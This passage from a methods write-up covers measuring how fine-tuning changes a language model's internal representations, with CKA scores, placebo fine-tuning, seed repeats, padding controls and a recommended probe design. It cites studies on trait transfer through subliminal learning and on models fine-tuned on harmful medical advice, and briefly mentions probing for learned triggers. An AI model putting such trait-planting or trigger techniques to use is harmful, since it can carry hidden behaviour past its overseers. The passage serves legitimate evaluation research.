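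The task inputs were also more useful for predicting forgetting. Across Wu's measurements, the loss of performance on earlier tasks had a rank correlation of 0.85 with drift on those tasks' own inputs. Ranking the methods only on general inputs would have made the memory table look safest. It protected general abilities, but it lost as much performance on earlier tasks as the single adapter did. The merged adapters retained earlier tasks best.

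Large gaps are more likely to survive a change of inputs. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies how a model can pick up a trait, such as a preference for owls, from another model's outputs. It measures how far fine-tuning moves a model along a direction associated with the trait, and tests a penalty that limits this movement on a chosen set of prompts. It uses three sets of prompts with the same purpose but different wording.

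| Training | Drift on set A | Drift on set B | Drift on set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.32 | 8.11 | 6.68 |
| Penalty computed on set A | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| Penalty computed on set B | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Penalty computed on set C | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

The model trained without a penalty moved most on every set, but the order of the other three depends on the set. Measured on set A, the penalties computed on sets A and C look equally good, but measured on set C, the set A penalty leaves a drift of 1.12 and the set C penalty leaves almost none. Prompts used in training give too favorable a result, so researchers should measure the change on a separate set.

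*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the distance between a model's average activations on several benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. With the proposed method, the activations stayed closer to the base model's than with standard fine-tuning on most benchmarks, but again not on all of them.

### Repeated seeds and irrelevant training

A stable score can still be hard to interpret. A CKA of 0.95 could reflect a large change for one model and layer and a trivial one for another, so it helps to compare it with the score computed on the same inputs for a change that is easier to interpret.

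Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. A new seed changes the order of the training examples and, for LoRA, the random starting values. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, applies this idea in several tests by training groups of five models that differ only in their seed. A good measure should give higher similarity to models within a group than to models from different groups.

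Suppose three runs on leaflets score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 against the base model, and three runs on contracts score 0.88, 0.93 and 0.89. The averages differ by 0.01, but the contract runs span 0.05, so these results don't support a ranking. Repeating the runs with different seeds won't reveal a poor choice of inputs, however, because every run uses the same inputs.

A second control is to fine-tune the same base model on irrelevant data, with the same number of steps, learning rate and type of adapter. This placebo shows how much change comes from fine-tuning in general. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) used placebos to study models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The smallest model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, originally recommended urgent care in 29.0% of 93 urgent scenarios. The rate fell to 10.8%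 after training on harmful advice and was 36.6% after training on correct advice, which was not significantly different from the original.

In another experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each scenario. The original Llama-3.1-8B then recommended urgent care more often, but the model trained on harmful advice barely responded. A placebo copy, trained on creative writing, showed no significant response either, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models could be due to chance. Without the placebo, readers might have wrongly attributed the weak response to the harmful advice.

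The correct-medical-advice placebo tests whether the harmful content matters, and the creative-writing placebo tests whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

Ciaperoni and colleagues applied these controls to the models' behavior and did not report CKA scores for the placebos. The same logic would solve an earlier problem, that narrow text can lower CKA by itself. In the simplified case where CKA = v / (v + s), v is the variance of the original activations and s is the variance of the change. Suppose a researcher gets these made-up scores:

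| Fine-tuning data | CKA on Wikipedia | CKA on math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (placebo) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Math | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Rearranging the formula gives s/v = 1/CKA − 1. On Wikipedia, this ratio is 0.11 for both models. On math problems, it is 0.33 for the placebo and 0.67 for the math model. Both models started from the same base, so v is the same within each column. Measured on math problems, math training therefore caused twice as much change as irrelevant training. Measured on Wikipedia, it caused no extra change. Without the placebo, the math model's whole drop in CKA, from 0.90 on Wikipedia to 0.60 on math problems, would have looked like an effect of math training.

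Placebo fine-tuning with the same number of steps may still change the weights less than the real fine-tuning, for instance if the model already predicts the irrelevant text well. Researchers should therefore report the size of the weight change for both models.

### Padding and other yardsticks

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of placebo. The study kept the weights of Gemma 2 2B fixed and adapted the model to label toxic comments by changing only its context. One method rewrote the instruction in words. Prompt tuning learned vectors to insert at the input, and prefix tuning learned vectors for the attention step of every layer. The placebo was padding of matching length, unrelated to the task.

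Padding produced a change with the same general form as the changes from the three real adaptation methods. At layer 6, a shift shared by all inputs accounted for 95% of the squared change under padding and 96% to 98% under the real methods. By layer 18, the remaining change spread over about 500 directions under padding and 476 to 573 under the real methods. But padding made the model worse at the task, so a researcher who saw only these figures might have mistaken it for a successful adaptation.

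The size of the change did differ. The table gives the average cosine at layer 18 between each input's activations with and without the added context, after subtracting each condition's average over inputs.

| Added context | Cosine with the original activations | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.845 | Worse |
| Rewritten instruction | 0.702 | Better |
| Prompt tuning | 0.473 | Better |
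| Prefix tuning | 0.155 | Better |

At a cosine of 0.845, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is still 53% of the new activation's length. So irrelevant context alone can cause considerable drift, but here it caused less than any of the useful adaptations did.

This experiment compared contexts rather than weights, so it doesn't directly test fine-tuning. But padding is useful in before-and-after studies when task inputs are longer than general inputs or contain extra instructions. Padding the general inputs with filler to match the length of the task inputs would show how much of the gap between the two sets comes from length alone.

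Known changes to the weights can also serve as a yardstick for fine-tuning. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) measures the effect of storing a model's weights less precisely. Its CKA-based measure found that the representations drifted by 1.4% with 8-bit weights and 4.2% with 4-bit weights. Fine-tuning that lowers CKA by 4% has therefore rearranged the representations about as much as 4-bit storage, a fairly aggressive form of compression, provided both changes are measured on the same inputs. *The Geometric Canary* also compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, but it averages the results over four types of prompt, so it doesn't show whether one type changed more than the others.

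### What a paraphrase check can test

Ciaperoni and colleagues checked whether their conclusions depended on the inputs, which few studies of fine-tuning do. They computed linear CKA between the original and harmful versions of the small Qwen2.5 model at each of its 24 layers, using 150 requests for medical advice. The early layers hardly changed, but the last three did, and the third-to-last changed most. They then repeated the analysis with paraphrased requests. The Pearson correlation between the two layer-by-layer profiles was 0.99, as it was across three fine-tuning seeds.

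This is good evidence that the concentration of change in the late layers does not depend on the exact wording of the requests or on chance in a single training run. A separate experiment also supports the importance of the late layers. When Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the harmful model's activations at the third-to-last layer with the original model's, the rate of urgent-care recommendations rose from 10.8% to 22.6%. Doing the same at the third layer had no significant effect.

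The check can miss differences between the profiles even when their correlation is 0.99. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so the profiles would correlate perfectly even if every layer had changed twice as much on the paraphrases. The correlation can also stay high when the most changed layer shifts to a nearby one. Suppose 1 − CKA is zero in the first 21 layers on two sets of inputs. In the last three layers, it is 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09 on one set and 0.09, 0.09 and 0.10 on the other. The most changed layer moves from the third-to-last to the last, but the correlation is still above 0.99.

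More importantly, every prompt in both versions asked for medical advice. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the topic, the purpose and roughly the length, so the input distribution barely changes. The check can't show whether the late layers also changed most on Wikipedia, code, or questions about cooking. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* similarly states that its results on three sets of prompts support robustness to wording, but not to every way of constructing the probes.

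Paraphrasing the prompts also doesn't change the sample size or the pooling rule. Ciaperoni and colleagues say they averaged their CKA values over prompts. If they computed a separate score for each prompt, with its tokens as rows, each score would come from very few rows and would tend to be too high. Scores from the paraphrased prompts would have the same error, so the original and paraphrased profiles could agree closely and both be inaccurate.

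Ciaperoni and colleagues' results for larger models show that the choice of whether to rescale units before computing CKA can matter more. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, linear CKA was lowest at the last layer, but they found that a few units with very large activations dominated this result. When they rescaled every unit to have the same variance, the lowest score moved to layer 13 of 32 in Llama and layer 15 of 36 in Qwen3, but stayed at the last layer in Qwen2.5-14B.

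### A design that varies all three choices

A study can vary the texts, the sample size and the pooling rule without much extra computing, because most of the scores come from the same activations. The choice of texts should come first, since each set of inputs answers a different question. For a model fine-tuned on pharmacy leaflets, a researcher could use these six:

| Probe inputs | Example | Question |
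|---|---|---|
| Held-out task inputs | Leaflets left out of training | How much did the processing of task text change? |
| Paraphrased task inputs | The same leaflets, reworded | Does the answer depend on exact wording? |
| Same topic, different format | Encyclopedia articles about drugs | Does the topic alone bring out the change? |
| Same format, different topic | Furniture instructions laid out like leaflets | Does the format alone bring it out? |
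| General inputs | Random Wikipedia and web pages | Did the processing of ordinary text change? |
| Another task | Math problems | Did the change reach an unrelated skill? |

Texts should be of similar length across all sets, because length affects averages over tokens. If the researcher suspects that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a trigger or a giveaway, the study should add a set of texts that contain it and a matched set of texts that don't.

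The researcher could compute the scores on 4,000 texts from each set and on random subsets of 1,000 and 2,000. If the score falls steadily as the sample grows, the smaller samples were too small. Ciernik and colleagues ran a similar check on ImageNet, using 1 to 40 images from each of 1,000 classes. Linear CKA settled at about 10,000 images and remained stable over 500 random samples of that size. A version of CKA that focuses on close neighbors needed about 30,000. The right sample size for a language model depends on the effective dimension. Debiased CKA or calibration by shuffling will reduce the error at any sample size.

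Three pooling rules are enough for most purposes: the last token, the average over all tokens, and one randomly chosen token per text. Before pooling, the researcher should look for tokens with extreme activations and compute the scores with and without them.

The models to compare are the base model, three copies fine-tuned on the task with different seeds, and three placebo copies. Running all seven on six sets of 4,000 texts means processing 168,000 texts. This takes little compute compared with fine-tuning on a large dataset, and the same runs provide the activations for every sample size and pooling rule.

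It also produces 10,368 scores (six sets, three sample sizes, three pooling rules, six fine-tuned models and 32 layers), so a researcher could find some to support almost any conclusion. The researcher should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. For example, it could be the average score over the last third of the layers, with 4,000 texts and averaged tokens, for the task copies compared with the placebo copies. The researcher can then use the other scores to test whether that result holds.

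When comparisons disagree, the pattern can also show what a result depends on. If the task copies look more changed than the placebos on leaflets but not on Wikipedia, the ranking is specific to the task text. If the result appears with averaged tokens but not with single tokens, it applies to summaries of whole texts. A result that appears only with 1,000 texts is probably a sampling error.

Some teams can't do six fine-tuning runs. The improvement that takes the least compute is adding a second set of inputs, which requires no training. After that, one placebo copy would probably be more useful than a second seed for testing whether the training data caused the change, while a second seed is more useful for determining which of two fine-tuned models changed more.

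Whatever the design, readers need some basic information to interpret a before-and-after score:

- where the probe inputs came from, how the researcher selected them, and whether any played a part in training
- the number of texts, their typical length, and the number of rows that each one contributes
- the token positions, the pooling rule, and any tokens left out
- the exact version of the score, the width of the layer, and the measured effective dimension
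- separate scores for each set of inputs and each layer, with the variation across seeds and random subsets
- the scores of at least one reference comparison, such as a placebo, on the same inputs
- the length of the average shift relative to a typical activation, since CKA ignores it

Publishing the probe texts as well would let other researchers run new models on the same inputs, which would rule out the choice of text as a cause of differences between studies.
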